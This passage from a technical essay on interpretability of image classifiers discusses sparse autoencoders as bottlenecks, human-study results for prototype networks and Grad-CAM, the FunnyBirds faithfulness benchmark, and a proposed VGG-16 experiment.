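A sparse autoencoder leaves a network's accuracy unchanged only while it stays outside the network. If someone replaces the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, for example to make every later step depend on the dictionary, the reconstruction errors can change the network's answers. The autoencoder then constrains the network's computation, much like a concept bottleneck without named concepts.

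Concept labels can also be used to interpret a trained network, not only to train one. Klotz and colleagues' classifiers recovered more of the bird attributes than the dictionaries did, without changing the underlying network. However, using labels after training cannot make the network's decision depend on those concepts.

### Tests with people and known parts

Few studies evaluate both approaches with the same test. *HIVE* (2021) compared Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heat map, with three networks designed to be interpretable: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. It included 19 studies, each testing one method on one task, with 950 participants in total. Participants took an average of 6.9 minutes per study with Grad-CAM, 6.6 with BagNet, 10.4 with ProtoTree and 13.6 with ProtoPNet. Comparing an image with stored examples may therefore take about 1.5 to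 2 times as long as looking at a heat map, although the times don't show which explanation people understood better.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether people found prototypes meaningful. When participants guessed a class from its prototypes, they were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But they considered only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. Both networks calculate their answers from their prototypes, so an explanation can be faithful and still mean little to the person reading it.

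People's ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. *FunnyBirds* (2023) tests faithfulness with computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. If removing the beak changes the network's output more than removing the tail, a faithful explanation should give the beak more importance. The benchmark converts different kinds of explanation into scores for each part, and the paper compares 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

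An experiment on bird images could test whether the interpretable CNN's filter loss offers anything that post-hoc analysis does not. One would train an ordinary VGG-16 and an interpretable one on the same images, then train a sparse autoencoder on the ordinary network's activations. One could then measure how often each dictionary feature and each interpretable filter responds to a single part of the bird, and how much the class score falls when it is set to zero. If the dictionary features did as well as the filters, the filter loss would have reduced accuracy without offering an advantage over post-hoc analysis.
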